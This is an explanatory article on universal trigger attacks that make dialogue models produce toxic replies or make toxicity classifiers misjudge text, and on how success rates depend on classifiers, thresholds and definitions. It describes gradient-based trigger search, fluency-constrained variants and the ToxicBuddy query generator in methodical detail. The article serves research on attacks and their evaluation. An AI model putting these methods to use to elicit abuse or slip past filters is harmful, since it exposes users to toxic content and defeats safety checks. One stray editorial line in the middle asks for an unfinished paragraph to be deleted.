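# Universal trigger attacks and toxicity classifiers in dialogue: how definitions, thresholds and classifier choice change measured success

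## What a toxicity trigger attack is and how its success is counted

A toxicity trigger is a short sequence of words or word fragments that an attacker finds by automatic search and adds to a text. The attacker wants either to make a chatbot reply abusively or to make a toxicity classifier misclassify the text. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a text, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be toxic under some definition. Developers use these classifiers as filters, and researchers use them to count how often an attack works.

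Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) studied these attacks in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*. They used DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft built from the language model GPT-2 and Reddit discussions, to generate both sides of 100 conversations. Each conversation starts from a sentence that sets the topic and runs for ten turns. On the third turn, the attacker sends a message designed to provoke a toxic reply. The whole message is called the attack utterance. The chatbot under test, which they call the defender, replies, and a toxicity classifier scores the reply. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the conversation counts as a success for the attacker. "Attack effectiveness" in their paper is the percentage of the 100 conversations in which the attacker succeeds.

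### Two goals

The phrase "attack against a toxicity classifier" can mean two things. In the conversation above, the attacker wants a toxic reply from the chatbot, and the classifier is only used to detect whether the reply is toxic. In other work the classifier is the target, and the attacker succeeds by writing something offensive that the classifier labels as harmless. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) contrasted the two in a diagram in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. In one setup, people try to elicit offensive messages from a chatbot. In the other, which Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had introduced in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), paid online workers earned points for offensive messages that a classifier marked as safe.

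Success is counted differently for each goal. When the attack targets the classifier, the classifier's verdict is what is being tested, so each text needs a separate label, normally from a human. The natural measure is then accuracy, and *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports it for both ordinary and adversarial text. The harm also differs. In *Optimus* (2025), a system for keeping toxic examples out of the data developers use to further train a chatbot, adversarial examples that fool the classifier stay in the training data.

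When the target is a chatbot, the classifier's verdict is usually the only evidence that an attack succeeded. If the classifier flags an odd but harmless reply, the measured success rate rises even though the attacker has fooled only the classifier. To guard against this, Mehrabi and colleagues let the attacker use only one classifier, Toxic-bert from the open Detoxify package, and then scored the replies with two others, Google's Perspective API and the safety classifier of Xu and colleagues. The attack still succeeded. Human raters judged about 20% of the replies toxic, which was close to Perspective's figure. The effect therefore did not depend on a single classifier, although its exact size remains open to argument.

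### From human attackers to automatic search

Early attacks came from people. Users attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay until its developers shut it down. Dinan and colleagues cited that episode in 2019, when they had workers attack a classifier and collected 3,000 offensive single messages over three rounds. Xu and colleagues used the same method on chatbots and gathered 5,784 dialogues. Annotators marked about 40% of the utterances as offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, replaced the human attacker with a search that uses a model's own gradients. The search was efficient and effective, but the triggers it found for GPT-2 were gibberish that a filter could easily spot. Two papers from 2022 brought automatic attacks closer to real conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues used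 one-word triggers to generate fluent attack utterances, and Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, trained a copy of GPT-2 to write queries that look harmless but still draw toxic replies.

The models in these studies were small and lacked the safety training that current chatbots receive, so the measured success rates are not reliable estimates for current chatbots. Wallace and colleagues attacked versions of GPT-2 with 117 million and 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Mehrabi and colleagues used the smallest DialoGPT. The chatbots of Si and colleagues ranged from about 90 million to 2.7 billion parameters and were trained to converse largely on text from Reddit and Twitter.

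### Access, universality and transfer

A trigger is universal if the same tokens work when placed in front of any input from a dataset, whereas an ordinary attack searches for new tokens for each input. Wallace and colleagues point out that this raises the threat, because once somebody has found the trigger, anybody can use it without knowing anything about the model. They applied the idea to both goals. Three prepended words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a six-token trigger led GPT-2 to generate racist text.

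Finding such a trigger does take knowledge. Wallace and colleagues assumed white-box access, meaning the attacker can look inside the model and compute its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. Si and colleagues assumed black-box access to the models they attacked, meaning the attacker can only send text and read the replies, like an ordinary user of an online chatbot.

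"Transfer" has two meanings in this literature, and a claim that an attack transfers is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant. In the first, a trigger found on one model also works on another, so an attacker without white-box access to the target can search on a model of their own and hope that the result carries over. Wallace and colleagues found their GPT-2 trigger on the smaller version and tried it on the larger one, where 58% of the outputs were explicitly racist, against 63% on the smaller. Mehrabi and colleagues use the second meaning, in which an attack made with one toxicity classifier also succeeds according to another, on the same chatbot.

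Score and threshold need the same care. In "You" Is Not Toxic placeholder

*(Drafting slip: delete the unfinished paragraph just above, which begins "Score and threshold need the same care". The section continues from here.)*

A classifier usually flags a text when its score is at or above a threshold, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) follows this convention for seven classifiers. The customary threshold there is 0.6 for the two Detoxify models and 0.5 for a classifier of offensive tweets. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) documents that Detoxify scores crowd together just below 1 for a wide range of toxic texts, so a higher score does not reliably mean a worse text.

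### Three jobs for a classifier

The attacker uses a selecting classifier to choose what to send. In the most effective variant of their method, Mehrabi and colleagues generate ten candidate utterances and send the one with the highest toxicity score. The evaluator uses a scoring classifier to decide whether the reply was toxic. A guarding classifier is part of the defence. In the two-stage chatbots of Xu and colleagues, it checks the user's message and the bot's reply, and if it flags either, the bot gives a stock answer or changes the subject. One model can do any of these jobs. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), for instance, scores replies with Llama-Guard-3-8B, which was built for guarding.

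Results become confusing when the same classifier both selects the attacks and scores them, because the evaluator loses an independent check. In Dinan and colleagues' experiment, workers' messages had to get past particular classifiers, which then had F1 scores of 0.0 on those messages. F1 falls to zero when a model catches none of the offensive texts, so the zeros follow from how the messages were selected. The classifier from the first round of repairs scored 0.0 on the second round of attacks, which had to get past it, but 32.1 out of 100 on the third, which had to get past its successor instead.

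Using the same classifier to run a defence and to score it has the opposite effect, making the defence look better than it is. Mehrabi and colleagues' defence masks words in the attacker's message and generates new replies until its classifier, Toxic-bert, accepts one. The defence was 100% effective when scored by Toxic-bert, but that result was almost guaranteed because Toxic-bert had already accepted the replies.

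Using one classifier for both selection and scoring is a subtler case, because it reads the attacker's message when selecting and the chatbot's reply when scoring. But Xu and colleagues observed that their chatbots often copy the input, so a phrase the classifier misjudges in the message could also be misjudged in the reply. How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an attack that samples many replies and keeps the most promising one. Its success rate was only modestly lower when a separate scorer picked the reply than when the final judge did. However, that scorer was trained by the same procedure as the judge, on data from the same distribution, so the test may understate how much the success rate would drop with an independent classifier.

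### The success rate as a formula

Let an experiment consist of $n$ attempts. In attempt $i$ the conversation so far is $h_i$, the attacker sends $a_i$, and the chatbot $M$ replies with $M(h_i, a_i)$. Write $s_C(r)$ for the score that classifier $C$ gives to a reply $r$, and $\tau$ for the threshold. The attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, s_C\big(M(h_i,a_i)\big) \ge \tau \,\right],$$

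where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A human verdict can take the place of the condition in brackets.

The definition of toxicity has no symbol of its own but enters through $C$, which was trained on examples that people had labelled under some definition. Its effect is easiest to see when humans judge the outputs. Wallace and colleagues read 100 GPT-2 outputs and found that 98% were "racial and/or offensive" but only 63% were explicitly racist, so the choice of definition changed the result by 35 points.

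Raising the threshold $\tau$ can only lower the rate. *BEAVER* (2025), a method for checking the risk of a model's outputs, counted 243 of 318 prompts as risky for Llama-3.1-8B at a Detoxify threshold of 0.4, and 201 at 0.8.

Si and colleagues sent one set of generated queries to DialoGPT and scored the replies in three ways. The toxic reply rate was 8.27% with Perspective, 3.70% with the safety classifier of Xu and colleagues, and 0.00% with a list of offensive words. The Perspective figure is a non-toxic-to-toxic rate, which counts a toxic reply only if the query itself fell below the threshold, while the other two count toxic replies to any query. This difference cannot explain the gap, because the extra condition can only lower the Perspective figure.

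The last choice is which conversations and chatbots to test, $h_i$ and $M$ in the formula. By the same Perspective measure, those queries reached 3.27% on a medium-sized BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's researchers, and 6.67% on a large one. Rates for ordinary posts also vary by source. On the smallest BlenderBot, non-toxic posts from 4chan's politics board drew toxic replies in 5.21% of all pairs, and posts from a Reddit forum about films did so in 0.45%.

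Errors in the classifier shift the rate in a way that one can calculate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the classifier flags, and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 0.6 and 0.46. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 on the first system, compared with 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

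False alarms distort the measured rate even more when successes are rare. With a hypothetical true rate of 2%, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the formula gives a measured rate of 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the counted successes are false alarms. Si and colleagues compared Perspective with their own reading of 950 sentences and report 92.9% agreement. That is respectable, but the 7.1% disagreement is about as large as the success rates they measured on the BlenderBots and DialoGPT.

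An evaluator must also decide what counts as one attempt. Xu and colleagues score only the last reply of each conversation in their 180-example adversarial test set. Others allow many tries and count a success if any of them works. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance becomes 98% after 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries and its rival one.

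Some toxic replies would have occurred without any attack. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs scored above 0.5 for toxicity when the prompts were non-toxic. Si and colleagues ran harmless queries for comparison and got toxic replies at a rate of 0.71% from both the medium and the large BlenderBot and 0.00% from DialoGPT. Their rates of 3% to 8% under attack are modest but still show an effect, provided that the classifier errs about equally often on replies to the attack and replies to harmless queries.

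## Searching for a universal trigger

Wallace and colleagues start from a meaningless trigger and improve it one token at a time. A token is a word, a word fragment or a single character, depending on the model. Each step has to replace a whole token, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an attacker can make pixels slightly lighter or darker to fool an image classifier.

The attacker first chooses the trigger's length. Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice. The attacker then fills every position with a neutral token, such as "the" for a model whose tokens are whole words or "a" for one whose tokens are word fragments. Wallace and colleagues also tried several random starts and got similar results, which suggests that the starting tokens matter little and that a model has many effective triggers.

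### The objective

To compare triggers, the attacker needs a loss, a number that is low when the model's output is close to what the attacker wants. The search looks for the trigger with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat{z}=\arg\min_{z}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(y,\,M(z;x_j)\big)$$

Here $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ are inputs, such as film reviews, and $z$ is a trigger. The semicolon means the trigger comes before the input. $M$ is the model, $y$ is the output the attacker wants, and $L$ is the loss. "arg min" selects $\hat{z}$, the trigger with the smallest average loss. In principle the average runs over the whole dataset, but in practice each step uses a batch, a small sample of inputs.

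The average over inputs makes the trigger universal. Without it, the same formula describes an ordinary attack on a single input. For the classifiers, Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one part of each dataset and measured their success on another part that the search had not used.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Trying every possible token would take too long. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an exact test of each one in each of six positions would take about 300,000 runs of the model per batch. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, had found a shortcut for attacks that change single characters. They estimated the effect of every possible change from one run of the model on the text (a forward pass) and one computation of the gradients (a backward pass).

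Wallace and colleagues adapted this shortcut to triggers. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers, and the gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. For a swap at position $i$ of the trigger, the estimated change in loss is

$$\Delta_i(v)=g_i\cdot(v-e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token, $v$ is the embedding of a candidate, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $e_i$, averaged over the batch. The dot marks a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The formula therefore takes the step from the old token to the new one and multiplies it by the slope of the loss. A negative result predicts that the loss will fall, so the attacker computes $\Delta_i(v)$ for every token in the vocabulary and looks for the lowest value.

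This invented example uses two-dimensional embeddings and a batch of two reviews. The current token is at (0, 0). The gradient is (1.0, 0.4) for the first review and (0.2, −0.8) for the second, so the average gradient is (0.6, −0.2). For candidate A, at (−1, 0.5), the estimated change is (−1)(0.6) + (0.5)(−0.2) = −0.7.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change, review 1 | Estimated change, review 2 | Average |
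|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | (−0.4, −1) | −0.8 | 0.72 | −0.04 |

The attacker tries A first because it ranks highest by the averaged gradient. C looks just as good as A against the first review alone, and B looks best against the second alone, but only A is expected to work on both.

### Checking the candidates

The estimate is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the slope at the current token stays the same all the way to the new one. That is reasonable when the two tokens are very close together, but they can be far apart. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, attributes errors in earlier searches to this distance. Suppose that in the invented example the current loss is 2.0 and real forward passes give 2.1 for A and 1.8 for C. An attacker who trusted the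 estimate would pick A and make the trigger worse.

*ADAPT* (2026), a study of prompt search, measured how well such estimates rank swaps in GCG, a later attack that relies on the same approximation. The top-ranked swaps produced a disproportionate share of the improvements, but improvements were spread almost evenly across the middle ranks, so the estimate had missed many good swaps. It is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the attacker still has to run the model on each candidate. Attackers continue to use the approximation because testing every swap takes far more computation. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants documents for a language model to retrieve, uses it to avoid one forward pass per vocabulary token at every step.

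Wallace and colleagues combine the shortlist with beam search, which keeps several partly improved triggers alive at once:

1. At the first position, take the $k$ candidates with the best estimates.
2. Put each one into the trigger and compute the real loss on the current batch.
3. Keep the best few triggers. Their number is the beam size.
4. Move one position to the right and repeat the procedure for each trigger kept.

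A larger beam helps when tokens work only in combination, since a token that looks second best alone may be best beside its neighbour. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search improved attacks on classifiers little or not at all, but helped substantially against a model that answers questions about a text. A longer shortlist of candidate tokens greatly improved the attack on a sentiment classifier. For GPT-2, they used 100 candidates per position and a beam size of one, which takes about 600 forward passes per batch for a six-token trigger.

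After a swap, a model that reads word fragments may split the same string of letters into different fragments from those the search chose. Wallace and colleagues therefore turn the trigger back into text after each swap and split it again, though with such short triggers this rarely affected the search.

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) describes the search as continuing with new batches until the loss stops falling. The final trigger is a local optimum, where no swap on the shortlist lowers the loss further, so it is not guaranteed to be the best one. Le and colleagues used this to build a defence that plants decoy words for the search to find.

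### From a wrong label to toxic text

The search is the same for every kind of model, and only the loss changes. Against a classifier, Wallace and colleagues use the cross-entropy of the wrong label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to that label. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.11. Against a toxicity classifier, the inputs would be toxic messages and the wrong label would be "non-toxic".

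A text generator has no label to flip. It also continues whatever the user wrote, so no trigger can force one exact reply to every input. Wallace and colleagues settled for outputs similar in content to a set of $m$ target texts, and minimised

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell_r}\log\big(1-p_{rji}\big).$$

Here $\ell_r$ is the number of tokens in target text $r$, and $n$ is again the number of inputs, which are now user messages. The term $p_{rji}$ is the probability that the model assigns to the $i$-th token of target $r$, given the trigger, the user's message $x_j$ and the earlier tokens of the target. The loss falls as these probabilities rise.

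At first they used racist tweets as targets and non-racist tweets as user inputs. Later they found that thirty racist sentences they wrote themselves, averaging about ten words, worked about as well, even without any user input in the search. The attack then took little computation, but the search no longer averaged over user inputs, which was supposed to make the trigger universal. Whether such a trigger works after an arbitrary message therefore has to be tested after the search.

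The search does not use a toxicity classifier. Its loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the thirty target sentences, and the attacker never scores the model's freely generated text. The target sentences therefore act as an unstated definition of toxicity. With racist targets, the loss does not favour triggers that produce threats or sexual insults, though a toxicity classifier might flag those too. An evaluator needs both the target sentences and the scoring classifier to interpret the attack's success rate.

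### What the 2019 triggers achieved

In the sentiment experiment, Wallace and colleagues barred words that openly express sentiment, because the search would otherwise have put praise in front of negative reviews and insults in front of positive ones. Accuracy on positive reviews still fell from 86.2% to 46% with a one-word trigger, 29.1% with three words and 13% with ten. A three-word trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

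Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, saw the same effect of trigger length on DistilBERT, a newer type of classifier. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 89.2% to 2.4% with a five-token trigger and to 0.4% with a ten-token trigger.

With the trigger, 63% of outputs from the smaller GPT-2 model and 58% from the larger one were explicitly racist. Part of the trigger was the name of a racial group, so the model might have been reacting to that word alone. Wallace and colleagues checked this by using the word as the whole prompt, and only 2% of 100 outputs were explicitly racist, which shows that the rest of the trigger mattered.

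However, they measured the 63% and 58% on outputs the model produced from the trigger alone, without a user message after it. They printed examples in which the trigger also worked in front of harmless messages, but did not report how often it did. The figures therefore show that the trigger is a strong prompt, but give much less evidence of how universal it is.

The comparison between the two models is also rough. With 100 outputs each, a gap of five points could easily be chance. Each output was supposed to get exactly one of four labels, but the published shares for the smaller model add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. Still, given the 2% baseline, it is hard to doubt that the trigger transfers. Subhash and colleagues later used it unchanged on OPT-350M, a model from another developer, and again got racist text. They observed transfer among models that split text into tokens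 in the same way, and this similarity may partly explain the result.

### Making triggers look natural

The search takes whichever token lowers the loss, regardless of grammar or meaning, and most combinations of tokens are nonsense. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, also attribute the nonsense to updating each token separately. The resulting triggers stand out from ordinary text. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, found that the words of one 2019 sentiment trigger had an average frequency of 14 in the film-review dataset, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews.

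Song and colleagues searched for phrases instead of separate tokens. They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Numbers, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly and let the generator turn the result into text. To keep the phrases readable, the search had to stay within a fixed distance of its starting point. Song and colleagues ran it from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting triggers by

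$$m_1 + 0.05\, m_2,$$

where $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy under attack and $m_2$ is how unlikely GPT-2 finds the trigger, measured as average loss per token. Low values are better for the attacker on both counts.

The new triggers were more natural than those from the 2019 method, but somewhat weaker. Eight-word triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews to 26.95%, compared with 15.51% for the 2019 method, and on negative reviews to 8.55%, compared with 2.85%. When people saw one trigger from each method, they chose the new one as more natural in 78% of cases. In judgements of single texts, 44% of the new attack texts passed as natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for real text. A careful reader therefore still had a fair chance of noticing something odd.

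Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the 2019 search and added two constraints. The first is a filter that allows only common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun. The second is a penalty on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. The score is the classifier loss, which runs from about 0 to 5, minus 0.00005 times the perplexity. A perplexity of 10,000 lowers the score by 0.5 and a perplexity of 1,000 by only 0.05, so the penalty mostly removes the worst gibberish. The resulting triggers cut accuracy from 0.91 to 0.04 on positive reviews and from 0.89 to 0.12 on negative ones.

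These figures are not comparable with the weaker ones from 2019, because the new triggers are openly insulting or admiring phrases, which Wallace and colleagues had barred. A classifier that labels a review negative when it opens with an insult is not obviously making a mistake. In the same experiments, repeating one plainly negative word three times cut accuracy to 0.38, and picking the best of some randomly sampled words cut it to 0.11.

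A readable trigger can change the correct answer because the phrase has a meaning. A chapter on fact-checking in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) addresses this with a term that rewards triggers for preserving the meaning of the original claim. The resulting triggers were less effective against the model, and good ones were harder to find. For chatbots, Mehrabi and colleagues added a language-model term to the search and called the resulting attack UAT-LM.

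### Why one trigger works on many inputs

For classifiers, the best-supported explanation is that the training data contain shortcuts. Wallace and colleagues examined models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They measured how closely each word goes with each label by its pointwise mutual information:

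$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class)=\log\frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}.$$

The value is high when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. Most of the trigger words ranked near the top for the attack's target label. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and put high-ranking words for "contradiction" in front of sentences that followed from their premises. One model's accuracy on these sentences fell from about 89% to between 1% and 4%. The model had learned to treat certain words as evidence for a label regardless of the rest of the sentence pair, which an attacker can exploit on any input.

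*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can find these shortcuts without any training data. The method first searches for artificial texts that a trained model assigns to a class with high confidence, then uses those texts instead of real ones to find triggers. On SNLI sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, a single trigger word cut accuracy from 90.95% to less than 0.6%, about the same as with real data. The words in the artificial texts also tended to have high mutual information with their class. The shortcuts are therefore present in the trained model, so keeping the dataset secret does not protect the model.

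Shortcuts in the data do not explain every trigger. For models that answer questions about a paragraph, Wallace and colleagues built twenty triggers for each type of question from words that often appear near correct answers. The best of these did only slightly better than inserting the attacker's chosen answer alone, while triggers found by search did much better. The models also relied on the type of question. When they reduced each question to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where".

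*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes Gao and Oates's finding that adding the same small shift to every token's embedding can make a classifier misjudge natural text. Universal weaknesses therefore do not depend on particular words. For recent models that also take images or sound, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points to gaps in safety training and to inputs unlike the training data.

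Subhash and colleagues studied GPT-2, the case closest to a toxic chatbot. They suggest that a gibberish trigger lands in the same region of the embedding space as the texts it was optimised to produce, so the model continues as it would after meaningful racist text. To test this, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer embeddings over each sentence, reduced the number of dimensions and compared groups of sentences. The racist trigger and its variants lay close to the target texts and to other racist texts, and further from positive sentences about the same racial groups.

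Two other triggers, on vaccines and the flat-earth theory, fit the idea less well. They lay close to sentences on both sides of the argument, and the model's output sometimes took the opposite side from the targets. These triggers seem to have captured the topic but not the opinion. Subhash and colleagues tested only a few triggers and warn that reducing the dimensions can give an incomplete picture. The distances are also only correlational evidence, because a trigger that reliably produces racist text might end up near racist text in the final layer regardless of why it works.

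## Fitting the attack to a conversation

A raw UAT trigger can still provoke a chatbot in the middle of a conversation, but it is gibberish, so a filter can easily spot it. Mehrabi and colleagues add that it could not succeed against a voice assistant, because speech recognition passes on only what resembles human language. The attacker also picks the trigger before the conversation starts, so it is unrelated to what the two sides have been discussing.

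One remedy, UAT-LM, keeps the trigger search and adds a term that favours likely wording. The other, UTSC, takes a single token from the search and has a chatbot write a message around it.

### Rewarding likely wording

In UAT-LM, the attacker looks for the trigger $z$ that maximises

$$f(z)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_i\mid z,\,y_{1:i-1})+\sum_{j=1}^{|z|}\log P(z_j\mid z_{1:j-1})\right].$$

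Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of toxic target texts, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. The first inner sum is high when the model is likely to continue the trigger with the target text. Wallace and colleagues had the same aim in 2019, but they minimised $\log(1-p)$, whereas Mehrabi and colleagues maximise $\log p$. Mehrabi and colleagues also add the second inner sum, which is high when the trigger's own tokens are likely.

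For each target, the two sums add up to $\log P(z,y)$, the log-probability that the model writes the trigger and then the target. As an invented example, suppose there is one target and two possible triggers. Trigger A has a probability of $10^{-30}$, and the target has a probability of $10^{-10}$ after it. Trigger B has a probability of $10^{-20}$, and the target has a probability of $10^{-12}$ after it. Under UAT, the attacker prefers A because the target is a hundred times more likely after it. Under UAT-LM, the attacker prefers B because the product of the two probabilities is $10^{-32}$ for B and only $10^{-40}$ for A.

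The new term does not guarantee a fluent trigger, since a large enough gain on the targets can outweigh odd wording. The formula also leaves out the conversation, so a trigger that reads acceptably by itself may still have nothing to do with what was said before it.

### Letting a chatbot write the message

UTSC stands for "unigram trigger with selection criteria", a unigram being a single token. The attacker proceeds as follows:

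1. Run the UAT search for triggers of length one and collect several of them.
2. Give these tokens and the conversation so far to a dialogue model, which writes ten candidate messages.
3. Score each candidate with a toxicity classifier, or average the scores of several classifiers.
4. Send one candidate, chosen by a fixed rule.

The dialogue model generates its messages from the conversation so far, so they tend to stay on the subject. They also tend to be fluent, because the attacker forces only one of their tokens.

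Mehrabi and colleagues compared three selection rules. In an invented example, five candidates have toxicity scores of 0.08, 0.31, 0.52, 0.67 and 0.88, and the threshold is 0.5.

- **UTSC-1:** send the candidate with the highest score, here 0.88.
- **UTSC-2:** send the lowest-scoring candidate that still reaches the threshold, here 0.52. If none reaches it, send the highest-scoring one. With only the first two candidates, that would be 0.31.
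- **UTSC-3:** send the candidate with the lowest score, here 0.08.

Only UTSC-2 depends on the threshold, and the attackers sometimes had to use its fallback. When they selected messages with Perspective alone, those sent under UTSC-2 averaged 0.50 on Perspective and varied widely, so some must have scored below the 0.5 threshold. Mehrabi and colleagues also considered message length as a criterion, but found no significant signal in it.

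Only the one-token seed is universal in this attack. The dialogue model writes a new message for each conversation, so an attacker can't publish a finished string for others to paste in, as they could with a UAT trigger. Anyone repeating the attack needs the seeds, a dialogue model and a classifier to select the messages.

How much the seed contributes is less clear, because Mehrabi and colleagues did not run the same procedure without one. Sampling ten messages and sending the most toxic might provoke a chatbot even without a seed. In one of their defence experiments, masking the seed before the chatbot replied cut the number of toxic replies by 75% under UTSC-1 and 50% under UTSC-2, but not at all under UTSC-3. The seed therefore seems to matter when the attacker selects for toxicity, though the rest of the message can also be enough to provoke a toxic reply. These percentages are based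 on few toxic replies.

### How natural the attacks were

Mehrabi and colleagues generated 100 conversations with DialoGPT. Half started from a sentence in Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations on mostly neutral topics, and half from a Reddit post. The attack came on the third turn, so it had some conversation history to fit. UAT and UAT-LM triggers were six tokens long. DialoGPT generated both the UTSC messages and the replies, so the experiment does not show whether a message generated by one chatbot would provoke a toxic reply from a different one.

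They measured how natural the attacks were with GPT-2's perplexity and with human ratings. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated 100 conversations for each of three attacks, with three workers per conversation. The workers scored the attack's fluency, its relevance to the earlier messages and the coherence of the whole conversation from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). They also marked whether the chatbot's reply was toxic. The table gives the average perplexity and the workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

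| Attack | Perplexity | Kappa, fluency | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, coherence | Kappa, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | about 10,000,000 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| UAT-LM | about 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| UTSC-1 | about 160 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| No attack | about 39 | – | – | – | – |

A model that assigned equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000 on any text. GPT-2 assigns UAT triggers a much lower probability per token than that model would, and UAT-LM triggers a probability only about five times higher. The perplexity of UTSC-1 messages is much closer to that of ordinary DialoGPT conversation, but still about four times as high. Length may account for part of the triggers' high perplexity, since language models predict the first few tokens of a text poorly and a trigger is only six tokens long.

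The human ratings showed the same pattern. UTSC-1 scored highest for fluency, relevance and coherence, and most of its fluency ratings were moderate or good. UAT scored very low on all three. Agreement among the workers was moderate, so individual ratings are noisy, but the difference between gibberish and a normal sentence is too large for that noise to explain.

Workers judged around 20% of the replies toxic for each of the three attacks. With 100 conversations per attack, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between attacks. The human ratings support the claim that UTSC-1 is more natural than UAT, but not the claim that it provokes more toxic replies. Mehrabi and colleagues also attacked DialoGPT by hand and succeeded in 10% of cases.

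They call their attacks "imperceptible", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The workers rated only conversations that contained an attack, and were not asked to pick out the attacker's message. A filter could also check for toxicity instead of odd wording. UTSC-1 messages had an average Perspective score of 0.61, above the study's threshold of 0.5. A guarding classifier that checks the user's messages, as in the two-stage chatbots of Xu and colleagues, would probably stop many of them.

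Later work made fluency part of the attacker's training. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) rewarded an attacking model both for eliciting unsafe replies from a target model and for writing messages to which the target assigned high probability. The target models had about 1 to 8 billion parameters and no safety training. Messages with lower perplexity succeeded more often, but training the attacker for success alone raised perplexity.

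### ToxicBuddy: learning from queries that worked

Si and colleagues' attack, ToxicBuddy, produces complete messages instead of a trigger. The messages score below 0.5 on Perspective, so that a toxicity filter on the user's side does not flag them. Each attack consists of one message and one reply, so the message does not have to fit an earlier conversation.

They first collected examples of non-toxic messages that draw toxic replies. They sent a random sample of a million posts from 4chan's politics board to two chatbots, the smallest BlenderBot model and TwitterBot, which has over 700 million parameters and was fine-tuned on Twitter data. They used Perspective to score every post and reply for toxicity, then kept the posts that scored below 0.5 but drew a reply scoring 0.5 or higher, roughly 52,000 for BlenderBot and 27,000 for TwitterBot.

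They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on each collection, which means they trained the existing model further to predict the next token of the collected posts. Each fine-tuned model generated 3,000 new queries. Of these, 4.6% were toxic for the BlenderBot collection and 7.7% for the TwitterBot one, but an attacker can filter out the toxic queries before sending any.

Many of the collected posts were questions, and many concerned race, gender or politics. Si and colleagues used these patterns to strengthen the attack on TwitterBot, where the basic version had a non-toxic-to-toxic rate of 23.47%. Starting each query with one of the 30 most common three-word sequences from the collected posts raised the rate to 32.60%, although two-word sequences lowered it to 19.57%. They also tried dividing the posts into 100 clusters by meaning and training only on the 25 whose replies had been most toxic on average,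 which raised the rate to 37.67%. Both changes that raised the rate also made the queries more alike, which suits an attacker but makes the attack less useful for finding a chatbot's different weaknesses.

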